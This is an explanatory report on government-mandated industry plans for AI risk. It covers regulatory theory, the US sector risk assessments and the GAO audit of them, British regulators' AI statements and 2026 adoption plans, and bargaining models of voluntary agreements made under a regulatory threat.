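# Government-mandated AI risk plans for individual industries

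## What is a government-mandated sector plan for AI risk?

A government-mandated sector plan for AI risk is a document that states how an industry will identify and manage the risks of the artificial intelligence it uses. A government orders the industry, or the public agency responsible for it, to produce the plan. The plan applies directly to deployers, which are organisations such as hospitals and banks that use AI systems in their work, and only indirectly to the developers that built those systems. Governments mandate plans by industry because the same system can do little damage in one workplace and a great deal in another.

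Suppose a hospital group, a bank and an electricity grid operator all use the same general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many tasks. The hospital uses it to summarise patients' records, the bank to sort fraud alerts, and the grid operator to condense fault reports. On long documents, the model occasionally leaves out a line. At the bank, a lost alert may cost a customer money, which the bank can usually pay back. At the hospital, the missing line may be a drug allergy. In the grid's control room, it may be the second of two faults that together threaten a blackout. A plan for each industry could include different precautions. Hospitals could have a pharmacist check allergies against the original record, banks could review a weekly sample of the alerts their system discarded, and grid operators could always show the raw reports on the control-room screen.

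Three separate plans could still overlook that all three organisations depend on one supplier. According to research by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, described in Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), even firms that buy from several AI providers may suffer simultaneous failures, because apparently independent systems often share infrastructure and data. Recent outages partly illustrate this. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, reports that a Microsoft failure in November 2026 interrupted email and the AI assistant Copilot worldwide, and that other faults surfaced within days at JP Morgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration. The Trump administration said it had no indication that these were linked, so the episode is evidence of dependence on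 shared services generally, not of one model failing in several industries.

### From mandate to revision

A sector plan starts with a mandate, which is a law, order or official instruction that requires a plan and specifies who must write it and by when. The drafter must then find out what AI the industry uses. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, list what a firm's own plan would contain: a record of current uses, a description of each system's purpose, and a thorough identification of possible failures and harms. An industry's plan needs the same inventory across many firms, some of them competitors reluctant to show one another their systems.

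A body outside the drafter then reviews the plan and may have power to reject it. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but could not determine what she was. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night, which is a reasonable guess about one accident. Review also takes time. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, cites figures from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which in 1973 took six months on average to approve a nuclear construction permit when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing to intervene.

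An approved plan has no effect until firms adopt it by writing procedures, setting budgets and making someone responsible for the work. A trade body may promise that its members will test their systems every quarter without being able to make them do it. Monitoring comes next, through audits, inspections and incident reports. Coglianese and Crum point to the Federal Aviation Administration's anonymous channel for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots as a model for reporting AI failures.

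The last stage is revision, which matters more for AI than for most machinery because a supplier can replace the model a hospital's software runs on between reviews. The European Union's AI Act requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems. In the United States, a White House memorandum under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called on federal agencies to test their systems in real conditions at least once a year and after significant changes. President Trump has since rescinded the order.

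### Who holds the pen

There are four likely drafters, and each knows and wants different things.

A trade body knows the common practice of its industry and can reach hundreds of firms at once. But its members fund it, so it will struggle to publish a commitment that a large share of them oppose. A single firm knows its own systems best but sees little of the risks it shares with others, and a small clinic or rural electricity company may have nobody able to do the analysis. Braithwaite accepted that government would have to keep inspecting firms too small to check themselves.

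A regulator that drafts the plan can enforce it if its powers extend that far. But it knows less about the systems than the firms do, and its plan can easily become a list of its own future activities, such as issuing guidance and holding workshops, that doesn't bind deployers. A ministry is even further from daily operations, but it controls money and can propose legislation. In the United States, the drafter may be a sector risk management agency, the federal department responsible for the security of one critical infrastructure sector, such as the Treasury for finance.

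When an industry drafts its own plan, the obvious worry is regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator is steered towards the industry's interests and away from the public's. This can also happen when an agency drafts the plan. Braithwaite quotes a former president of the American drug manufacturers' association, whose members had commented on 60 proposed regulations over three or four years. At least a third never appeared in final form, and every one "picked up a significant part of our suggestions". An official of the British counterpart told Braithwaite that many government regulations originated in the association's own offices. Those are two remarks from one industry several decades ago, but they are reason enough to check who influenced a plan as well as who is named as its author.

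### Other ways to regulate the same hospital

Governments have several alternatives to ordering a plan. The table applies five arrangements to the hospital that uses a model to summarise records.

| Arrangement | What government fixes | What the hospital would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule prescribing a technology | A particular method or feature | Display the original allergy record beside every summary |
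| Rule prescribing a result | A level of performance | Keep omitted allergies below a set rate, by whatever means it likes |
| Management-based regulation | A duty to analyse risks and plan for them | Work out where summaries could hurt patients, choose its own measures, and document both |
| Voluntary self-regulation | Nothing | Follow an industry code if it wishes |
| Co-regulation | Approval and enforcement of rules that industry drafts | Obey the hospital association's code once a public authority has approved it |

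A sector plan falls under existing types of regulation, depending on its design. If nobody outside the industry checks it, it is voluntary self-regulation, despite its official status. If an authority approves and enforces it, it is co-regulation. If it requires each firm to do its own analysis, it works as management-based regulation.

Rules that prescribe a technology are easy to check, but regulators can easily get them wrong. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI systems. A model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes that correlate with race, and a blunt ban may stop developers from finding that out. Rules that prescribe a result suit narrow tasks better than broad ones. A regulator can hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same test as any other brake, but it is much harder to choose a test for a model that both drafts letters and reads fault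 reports. Coglianese and Crum would accept a mix of approaches, such as a fixed rule that a chatbot must answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line, within a wider duty to manage risk.

According to Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, self-regulation ranges from private arrangements without any legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. Co-regulation belongs at the state-enforced end. The US government currently leans towards the voluntary end for AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with those companies instead of regulating them.

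Companies are often able to police themselves. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite visited, the parent company sent three inspectors unannounced twice a year, for more than a week each time, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, with advance warning. But he doubted whether firms would act on findings that cost them money.

### When a duty to plan makes sense

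The standard account of management-based regulation is Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which studies its use in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Under this approach, the law directs firms to plan towards a public goal and lets them decide how to reach it. Coglianese and Lazer argue that it can work well when the regulated firms differ widely from one another and the results that matter are hard for a regulator to monitor. Government can instead prescribe specific measures if firms are alike, or specific results if those are easy to observe.

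Food and chemicals show both conditions. Meat inspectors used to poke and smell meat for signs of contamination, according to Coglianese's *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation*, an undated note from the early years of this approach. This was not enough, because there were too many plants handling too many kinds of food, and officials could rarely trace a case of food poisoning back to its source. US law came to require food companies to find the points in their own processes where contamination could enter, and to control them. Similar duties to prevent chemical accidents applied to more than 25,000 facilities under the workplace safety regulator and more than 70,000 under the environmental regulator. Accidents at such plants often result from the way parts interact, so a standard for each part would not prevent them. Something similar could happen in the grid control room, where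 a shortened report, a tired operator and a muted alarm might be harmless separately but cause an accident together.

Firms already have some reason to prevent disasters, but Coglianese argues that their own losses and legal liability do not cover the full cost to society, and that managers may give too little thought to rare events. Firms have the best information about their own processes, and planning laws are meant to make them use it. Coglianese and Starobin (2020) also stress this advantage in *Management-Based Regulation*. Coglianese and Crum cite measured reductions in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness under planning laws, but warn that good results are never guaranteed.

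AI deployment across the whole economy is plainly varied enough to meet the first condition. Coglianese and Crum list uses from medicine to investment advice, and add that the models themselves differ in structure, training and data. It is less clear that deployment within one industry is varied enough. Fifty banks that use the same model to sort fraud alerts are alike in at least that respect, and a uniform rule might serve them better than fifty analyses. There is also a tension in the idea of a sector plan, because an industry has to be varied enough that government cannot write the rule, yet uniform enough that one document can be useful to all its members. Where firms vary a great deal, the sector plan can do little more than call for each firm to write its own.

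The second condition depends on the task. A hospital can check a skin-cancer detector's results against later biopsies, but it can't as easily count the consultations in which a fluent AI summary left a doctor slightly misinformed. Coglianese and Crum write that for many AI systems, the outputs of concern are too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that general-purpose AI lacked the quantitative risk estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical fields.

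So AI often meets the second condition, which is awkward as well as convenient. A regulator that cannot observe the results must judge a plan by the quality of the management it describes, and Coglianese and Lazer concede that nobody is quite sure what "good management" is. A firm can also complete every section of a risk plan without changing anything on the ward.

Braithwaite's remedy for unwilling firms was enforced self-regulation. He later developed the idea with Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), for which the 1982 article laid the groundwork, according to a chapter in *Regulatory Theory*. Government would require each company to write its own rules. An agency would hear from citizens' groups, then approve the rules or send them back, and breaches of the approved rules would be punishable by law. The company would pay for its own inspectors, and it would be a crime for their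 director not to report that management had overruled them. Braithwaite recognized that company lawyers would go over the drafts more carefully than any official, and he had no satisfactory answer to that. He ruled out negotiation for some hazards. He thought, for example, that a single national limit on coal dust should apply to all mines.

### Four tests for a plan

These arguments suggest four questions to put to any sector plan, whoever wrote it.

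1. Does the plan rate specific risks by likelihood and impact? "AI may produce errors" is not a risk rating; "summaries omit allergies about once in a thousand records, and such an omission can kill" is. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objects that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate either quantity. The objection has force, so rough bands are enough to pass, and a plan may mark a risk as one it cannot estimate if it names the risk and gives the reason.

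2. Does it commit named parties to something they would not otherwise do? Braithwaite expected voluntary programmes to stop violations that cost a company money, along with some that cost it nothing, and commonly to ignore recommendations that went much further. The telling commitments are therefore the expensive ones. This is the hardest test to apply, because it needs some idea of what firms were already doing.

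3. Can an outsider reject it? An invitation to comment does not count. The reviewer needs the power to send the plan back, and enough knowledge to see when it should. Research on voluntary programmes points the same way: *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

4. Does ignoring it have a consequence? This could be a fine, a lost licence or contract, or a fallback rule, the requirement that government would impose if no acceptable plan appeared. Braithwaite proposed punishing a company more severely for having no rules than for breaking them. Industry bodies struggle to supply penalties themselves, partly because punishing a member may violate antitrust law, and the effective ones borrow the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaign groups. How credible that threat is also affects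 what an industry will agree to write down in the first place.

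## What came back when governments asked for sector AI plans?

The United States and the United Kingdom have both requested documents on AI sector by sector, but neither government ordered an industry to write a plan for its own AI risks in the cases below. In 2023 President Biden told federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure. In 2024 British ministers asked regulators to explain how they were approaching AI. In 2026 industry figures appointed by the British government published plans for increasing AI use in their sectors. These cases are indirect evidence about a true sector mandate, because each differed from one in either who wrote the document or what it covered. In all three, the drafters mostly supplied what the request named and little else.

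### The American risk assessments

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the nine sector risk management agencies 90 days to assess how AI could endanger their sectors and how to reduce the danger, and required them to repeat the assessment every year. The agencies sent the results to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinated the work. They submitted 17 assessments in January 2024, one for each of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which range from dams to financial services, and one for a subsector.

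CISA supplied a template and a preliminary list of three kinds of risk. The first was attacks that use AI, such as a convincing fake message that tricks an engineer into giving up a password. These can hurt even a company that has no AI of its own. The second was attacks on AI systems that a sector runs. The third was failures in an AI system's design or operation, without any attack. Only this third category covers the grid operator whose model omits a line from a fault report.

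The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, then checked all 17 assessments against six activities from existing federal guidance on risk. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records whether each assessment addressed each activity fully, partially or not at all.

| Activity | Fully addressed, out of 17 | Where the others fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two did so in part |
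| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 did so in part, nearly all without likelihood; one did not do it |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identify mitigations | 16 | One did not do it |
| Link mitigations to risks | 0 | Seven did so in part; ten did not do it |

The agencies could say what AI their sectors used, and nearly all could list precautions, but they did badly on the steps in between. Those steps matter because the level of risk determines which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose an electricity company faces one failure that would cost $100 million and happens about once in 20 years, and another that would cost $1 billion and happens about once in 10,000 years. The smaller failure costs an average of $5 million a year and the larger one $100,000, so the company should probably deal with the smaller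 one first, although ranking them by impact alone would put the larger one first.

The precautions were sensible. One assessment listed testing, backup systems and a kill switch for a compromised AI system. But without a link to particular risks, an operator can't use such a list to decide whether to spend money on a kill switch or on, for example, showing the raw fault reports on the control-room screen. GAO describes one assessment that identified risks from using AI to configure and run networks and stated that there were multiple strategies for keeping those networks reliable, but did not name any.

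### Why the assessments fell short

The agencies complained about the 90-day deadline, which is short for a first survey of a whole sector. Most also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they had little data on uses or risks. CISA officials told the auditors that this shortage of historical data might continue. The lack of data is a real difficulty, and it is the basis of Fry's objection to risk ratings.

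The template is the more convincing explanation. According to GAO, DHS's original guidance left out the likelihood of a risk, the level of risk and the matching of precautions to risks. The assessments lacked the same things, and most agencies said they had followed the guidance. One assessment did identify likelihood, despite the same deadline and template. GAO withheld the names of sectors because the material was sensitive, which makes it hard to tell whether that agency had better data or made more effort.

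Agencies did the drafting, so these gaps can't be blamed on industries protecting themselves. The exercise didn't require hospitals, power companies or other firms to do anything, though some agencies consulted them. In a questionnaire, GAO asked the sector coordinating councils, which represent private firms, how the consultation had gone.

Review of the assessments was also weak. DHS received them, but it had written the template and, as the lead agency for several sectors, had drafted some of the assessments itself. GAO was independent and thorough, but it reported eleven months after the agencies submitted their assessments and could only make recommendations.

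The assessments did teach the government something about AI in its infrastructure, which it had known little about. The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. They reported that their sectors mostly used AI for functions that were already partly automated, and expected more complex uses later. CISA analysed the assessments together, and DHS drew on that analysis for safety guidelines that it issued to infrastructure operators in April 2024. But operators were free to ignore the guidelines, so the exercise fails the last of the four tests, which is whether ignoring a plan has a consequence.

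### From a second round to a pause

Because the assessments were required every year, drafters could correct a poor first attempt, and for most of 2024 they seemed to be doing so. CISA held workshops with the agencies in July and issued a new template in August. It linked precautions to specific uses of AI and suggested percentages or rankings for risks, but GAO found that it still did not fully address likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS fix this quickly and share the result with every agency. DHS agreed and estimated that it would finish by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due at the end of January.

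President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than two weeks before the second round was due. A 2021 law still gives the agencies a general duty to assess risks to their sectors, but the duty to report on AI every year came from the order.

A second order, Executive Order 14239 of March 2025, then stopped the wider work by starting a review of federal infrastructure policy. The review covers National Security Memorandum 22, which Biden issued in April 2024 to set out how agencies should manage risks to each sector. DHS has told GAO that nobody can develop sector-specific risk assessments until the review ends. As of July 2026, DHS estimated that it would carry out GAO's recommendation by 31 March 2027, two years later than its first estimate and more than three years after the original assessments.

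A president can easily revoke a mandate that rests on a predecessor's signature. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, would put part of the work into law. Route Fifty's *Lawmaker proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* describes the bill as introduced in June 2026. The bill would require CISA to work with the agencies to update the security plans of all 16 sectors within a year of enactment, then reassess them every two years. Congress would receive each plan within 30 days of its completion.

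Some of the existing plans are more than a decade old, according to Warner's office. The 2024 memorandum already called for an update every two years, but agencies have not consistently met that schedule. A statute would be harder to pause than the memorandum, but it would not by itself improve the plans.

The bill's subject is also narrower than that of the 2023 order. The updated plans would have to account for threats such as AI-enabled hacking and deepfakes, which come mainly from outside a sector. Route Fifty mentions no requirement to examine failures in the AI that the sector itself deploys, and no penalty for a weak plan. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association supports the bill, but that is little evidence of whether an industry would accept a plan that constrained it, because agencies would write these plans.

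### What British regulators published in 2024

The British government began with principles instead of a risk assessment. Its 2023 white paper set out five for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. Existing regulators were to apply them in their own fields, with no new law for the time being. On 1 February 2024 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the communications regulator Ofcom to publish an update on its approach to AI by 30 April (*Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*, 2024).

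An annex suggested that Ofcom's update could describe how AI fell within its legal powers, the risks in its field, what it was doing about them, and its plans for the next twelve months. Ofcom could also state how many staff worked on AI, how much money it had for that work, and what skills it lacked. But Donelan left the form and substance to Ofcom, and was happy for it to refer to material it had already published.

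LexBlog's *Background* lists thirteen regulators that received such letters, including the Bank of England, the medicines regulator, the nuclear safety regulator and the schools inspectorate. All thirteen responded quickly, and their responses appear in the UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024), which ministers published on 1 May.

The plans varied in quality. techUK, the trade body for the British technology industry, judged that the most comprehensive came from four regulators with long experience of digital markets: Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority. It called the update from the energy regulator, Ofgem, "light", though Ofgem was also consulting on AI separately. The Information Commissioner's Office said that existing data protection law could deal with the risks of AI. That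 may be right for personal data, but an agency assessing its own powers is likely to find them sufficient.

The most revealing figure came from the medicines regulator, which had the equivalent of about three full-time employees working on AI as a medical device and expected to have 7.5 a year later. techUK thought this very unlikely to meet demand. Its members want regulators to approve their products promptly, so it isn't a neutral judge of staffing, but three people is still a small number. The regulator's figure followed a suggestion in the government's annex that regulators report staff numbers. The American template had a similar influence, since it left out likelihood and the agencies mostly did too.

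The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reached a similar view about resources in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), calling the government's £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient". An equal split would have given each of the thirteen regulators about £770,000. The committee also wanted an analysis of whether regulators needed new powers, and urged the next government to be ready to legislate if existing powers and voluntary commitments proved inadequate.

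These statements set out the regulators' own planned work. A bank or hospital could learn from them which issues its regulator cared about, but they gave it no new duties. Ministers promised to review the statements but claimed no power to send one back, and had said only that a legal duty to consider the principles might become necessary later. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, the government had already asked regulators in a 2022 paper to concentrate on high risks and to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens. A regulator that produced a modest list of guidance and workshops was therefore doing what the government had asked.

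According to the same study, the government had accepted that working sector by sector could lead to contradictory rules and overlapping responsibilities. The four digital regulators had set up a forum in 2020 partly to avoid this. The committee wanted to go further, with a central steering group that could direct regulators where their responsibilities overlapped. For example, a hospital that uses AI to rank job applicants might have to satisfy both the equality regulator and the data protection regulator, and neither regulator's statement alone would cover all the requirements.

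### The adoption plans of 2026

The most recent British documents look more like sector plans, because people from each industry wrote them. The government appointed "AI Champions" for the priority sectors of its industrial strategy and published six of their plans on 8 June 2026. The clean energy plan was interim, and a financial services plan has followed. techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* found no sign of a plan for defence.

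*AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), the page by Dungey, Yu and colleagues that introduces the collection, gives the collection's purpose as accelerating AI adoption "with a pro-worker approach". Ministers wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

Five of the plans, all titled *AI Adoption Plan* (2026), are complete enough to compare. Hallett's plan for life sciences contains six proposals, Davies's for the creative industries contains eight, and Dungey's for advanced manufacturing contains five. Gallagher's plan for digital and technology firms sets out three actions and five requests to government. Sayed's plan for professional and business services, such as law and accountancy, is a work programme with four priorities.

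The table sorts these 31 items by their main effect. An item counts as speeding adoption if it mostly offers money, training, data, computing power, publicity or easier rules. It counts as constraining use if it would mostly limit what firms do with AI or protect people from it. Some items do both substantially.

| Plan | Speeds adoption | Does both | Constrains use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences (Hallett) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
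| Creative industries (Davies) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Advanced manufacturing (Dungey) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Digital and technologies (Gallagher) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Professional and business services (Sayed) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 7 | 3 |

Another reader might classify a few items differently. Sayed's first priority, for example, is to encourage small firms to adopt AI, but it counts as mixed because one of its two tools is a security check. Even if every mixed item counted as a constraint, the items that speed adoption would still outnumber the rest by two to one.

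The three constraints are also fairly soft. Hallett wants protection against dismissal or discipline based solely on an opaque algorithm, and a national framework under which a human professional always has final responsibility. Employers could also sign agreements with unions before expanding their use of AI, and would move staff to other work instead of making them redundant. These would be substantial commitments, but Hallett proposes only to encourage employers to sign.

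Davies proposes that government and industry work with the unions to write a public statement that AI should support creative workers and not displace them. She also asks the government to continue its work on copyright, the labelling of AI content and digital copies of people's likenesses. In March 2026, the government had already announced the specific measures she lists, so this recommendation adds little.

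Hallett's framework depends on human oversight, which may be a weak safeguard. The Commons committee warned in 2024 that a human in the loop might be "unequal to the power and complexity of the AI model", and put more emphasis on testing what models produce. Hallett expects AI to help radiologists spot early tumours with "near-perfect accuracy", but doesn't estimate how often it would miss one or set a test it must pass before they use it. A risk plan for the same sector would probably start with that estimate and that test.

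Risk appears in all five plans, usually as a barrier to adoption. Davies cites a survey in which 10.1% of creative businesses said that distrust of the safety or transparency of AI products had prevented or delayed their use of AI, compared with 5.7% of all businesses. Gallagher reports that firms often worry less about whether AI can do a task than about whether it can do it safely, consistently and in a way that someone can audit. Such a barrier can be removed by making the systems safer or by reassuring the people who are worried. Both would count as success under a brief to increase adoption, but only making the systems safer reduces harm.

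In manufacturing the two aims largely coincide. Dungey points out that an AI failure in a factory can affect quality and safety, so firms want stronger evidence before they expand a trial, and he proposes testing and assurance to supply it. This is the closest the plan comes to a safeguard, but he doesn't say what a system would have to achieve or who would decide whether it had. His proposed programme would move from one phase to the next on evidence of productivity, effects on workers, operational value, industry investment and the ability to copy what worked, but the criteria don't include accidents or near misses.

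Sayed warns that employees in professional firms are using AI tools outside official systems, which the plan calls "shadow AI", and that three-quarters of firms are not ready on basics such as data and monitoring. A solicitor could paste a client's confidential contract into a chatbot without the firm knowing. Sayed's main answer is a short questionnaire that small firms can use to check their AI security. It may well help those that fill it in, but a firm that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use will struggle to answer accurately.

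The authors know their industries through their jobs, which also give them an interest in the outcome. Dungey is the chief technology officer of the High Value Manufacturing Catapult, according to HVM Catapult (2026), and his plan would build on its work. Davies runs Abbey Road Studios, and her plan includes a series of "Abbey Road AI salons". Both connections are open and unsurprising, since the government had sought industry leaders.

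The champions' mandate best explains why their plans contain so little about risk. Their task was to get AI used, and a register of hazards would not have done that. This isn't evidence of bad faith, and several champions were frank about the downsides. Hallett writes that the sector should not claim that AI won't take any jobs. Davies warns that automating junior tasks could close off the usual routes into creative work, and that checking and correcting AI output can take up the time it was supposed to save. Readers cannot tell from these plans what the same people would have written if the government had asked them for safeguards.

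No outside body had to approve the plans, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) calls them independent and "not formally part of government strategy", but ministers promise to meet the champions every quarter to track delivery. They also announced schemes worth more than £200 million, including a £100 million fund for testing AI tools in working businesses. An earlier government provided £10 million for regulators' AI skills in 2024. That funding had a different purpose, but the difference in size suggests that more money has gone to AI adoption than to regulators.

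The government did fund one protective proposal, giving £20 million to the Early Careers Jobs Alliance that Gallagher had suggested. Employers in the alliance would commit to redesigning entry-level jobs instead of cutting them. Gallagher co-chairs it with the leader of the trade union Prospect. Employers can choose whether to join.

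## Why would an industry write a plan that constrains it?

The British champions had little reason to propose anything burdensome, since ministers had asked them for more AI and threatened nothing. An industry has more reason to accept limits when it expects something worse if it refuses. Economists have studied this kind of bargain since the 1990s, mostly in pollution control. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) describes how German energy companies made voluntary commitments under the threat of a carbon tax, and Norwegian firms did so under the threat of a packaging tax.

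### The uses of inside knowledge

The first reason to let an industry draft its own plan is that it knows its operations better than a regulator does. Carrigan, Febrizio and Shapiro (2020), in *Regulating Agencies*, describe regulators as having less information than the firms they oversee, limited means of watching them, and often different aims. A hospital group knows which wards use AI summaries, how often nurses correct them, and whether its pharmacists have time for another check. An official without this knowledge might order a check of every summary, even for patients who take no medicines, when the hospital could probably get the same protection for less money.

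Firms may also be more willing to follow rules they helped to write. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) argues that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's own sense that it ought to comply. A plan written by hospital pharmacists might well have that advantage, though it is less obvious that one written by a trade body's lawyers would.

But an industry can use the same knowledge against the public. If a trade body knows of a cheap software setting that would flag most missing allergies, it can leave that setting out of the plan. It can also fill the plan with things its members already do, and a reviewer who has never seen the wards may mistake these for new commitments.

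A less obvious danger, according to the theory of regulatory capture, is that some firms may want strict rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. A few firms share the gains, so each has good reason to lobby, while the cost to any one customer is too small to be worth fighting. Capture can also happen without bribes, because an agency that gets most of its information from an industry can come to see problems the way the industry does.

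Large companies may favour a strict plan because their smaller competitors can't afford to comply. For example, if the largest hospital chains drafted a plan that required a £200,000 outside audit of every AI system each year, they could afford it but a small clinic could not. The audit might be a real safeguard and still benefit the chains, so a strict plan isn't proof that its drafters acted in the public interest. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2001) lists getting ahead of competitors among the strategic uses of such agreements, along with a lighter regulatory burden and a better image with customers. Hansen (1997) warns that a deal between a regulator and an industry can raise the cost of compliance and leave society worse off. In Hansen's models, giving the legislature a veto reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

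### Bargaining under a threat

The best-known model of these deals is in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998). An earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), covers the same subject. In the simplest version, a regulator bargains with one polluting firm. If they agree, the firm cuts its pollution by the agreed amount. If they don't, the legislature may impose a law. The firm accepts a deal if it costs less than complying with the law would, multiplied by the probability that the law passes. The regulator accepts a deal if it is at least as good for society as the expected outcome without one.

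Segerson and Miceli showed that with a single firm there is always some deal that the firm and the regulator both prefer. The firm generally has to cut pollution more when a law is more likely, and a strong enough threat may produce the best level for society. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) gives two reasons why deals are so easy to reach in such models. Both sides prefer a certain result to an uncertain one, and the regulator saves the effort of getting a law passed.

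This illustration uses invented numbers and is much simpler than the published models. The safeguard is a pharmacist's check of AI summaries, and its level is the share of summaries checked. The fallback rule would require a level of r = 0.8, and it takes effect with probability p. Checking every summary would cost the hospitals £10 million a year if they designed the system themselves and £15 million if government imposed one.

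Without a plan, the average safeguard level would be p × r, so a regulator who cares only about that average would accept any plan that offers at least p × r. The hospitals would expect to pay p × r × 15 without a plan. Their own checks cost 10 per unit, so the highest level they would offer is p × r × 15/10.

| Chance of the fallback rule (p) | Least the regulator accepts | Most the hospitals offer | Hospitals' cost at the lower figure | Hospitals' expected cost with no plan |
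|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.12 | £0.8 million | £1.2 million |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | £2 million | £3 million |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | £4 million | £6 million |

The plan falls between 0.40 and 0.60 at p = 0.5, and between 0.08 and 0.12 at p = 0.1. It is five times weaker in the second case only because the threat has changed, since the hospitals' knowledge and the danger to patients are the same.

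If the industry makes the offer and the regulator can only accept or reject it, the hospitals will probably offer the lower figure, because they gain nothing by offering more. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) get a similar result in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*. In their model of what companies reveal to investors, the extra disclosures are mostly just enough to prevent regulation. At the lower figure, the hospitals save £2 million when p = 0.5, while patients are no better protected on average than with no plan and a 50% chance of the rule.

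A regulator could hold out for more, but it would need to know how much more the hospitals would accept. If the hospitals claimed that their own checks cost £14 million instead of £10 million, their highest offer at p = 0.5 would appear to be 0.43 instead of 0.60. This is one reason why planning rules work best, as Carrigan and colleagues note, when the regulator can evaluate the plans.

The starting point is also hard to find. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, zero means the firm has already taken every precaution that pays for itself, so anything above zero is a real concession. Real plans don't identify that starting point. If the hospitals were already checking 30% of summaries to avoid lawsuits, a plan to check 40% would add only 10 percentage points.

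### Who sets the odds

So far p, the probability of a law, has been fixed, but an industry can try to lower it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats this probability as the outcome of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmental groups. In the hospital example, lobbying that cut p from 0.5 to 0.1 would shrink the plan from 0.40 to 0.08 and save the hospitals £3.2 million a year. The hospitals might find lobbying cheaper than paying for pharmacists.

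They could also act early. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm can make some improvement before talks begin, which leaves the regulator with less to gain from a law and so less reason to push for one. Suppose the hospitals start checking 20% of summaries, and p falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Without a deal, the regulator would now expect an average of 0.38 (0.3 × 0.8, plus 0.7 × 0.2), so it will accept a slightly weaker plan than before. In the model, early action makes society worse off when the talks end in an agreement, but better off when the regulator's only option is to legislate. The harm arises only if the regulator can raise the probability of a law. If it can influence only how strict the law is, early action doesn't affect welfare.

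Voluntary AI codes that appear shortly before a government considers rules may reduce harm immediately and still lead to a weaker plan later.

A government that wants a demanding plan can raise p by writing the fallback rule, and the date it takes effect, into the mandate. US regulators have a similar power over bank resolution plans, which describe how a failing bank could close in an orderly way. If a bank doesn't correct a deficient plan, regulators can impose tighter requirements on it. The British letters of 2024 included no fallback rule.

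### Keeping the promise

An industry can also agree to a plan and then ignore it. If we treat the hospitals as a single firm that has promised a level of 0.40, keeping the promise costs the firm £4 million, so it does so only if the expected penalty for breaking the promise is more than £4 million. The penalty therefore has to be above £40 million if the chance of detection is 10%, or above £8 million if the chance is 50%.

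Imposing the fallback rule on a firm that breaks its promise would be too small a penalty here. The rule would cost the firm £12 million a year, so a 10% chance of being caught and having to follow it for one year has an expected cost of only £1.2 million. The firm would gain by breaking its promise unless inspectors caught it more than a third of the time or the rule lasted for several years.

Glachant (2004) models pollution agreements with imperfect enforcement, because most of them are not legally binding. In the model, when the polluter can also lobby, an agreement never achieves the level of pollution that is best for society. In some cases it still does better than legislation, because the polluter can lobby to weaken the law too.

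### What the arithmetic leaves out

Free riders are the most serious omission, because a sector plan covers many firms. Dawson and Segerson give an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and threatens a tax of $4 a unit if the firms miss the target. If both firms voluntarily cut to 8 units, each earns $96. If only one takes part, it must cut to 6 units and earns $84, while the other still emits 10 and earns $100. If neither takes part, the tax leaves each with $64.

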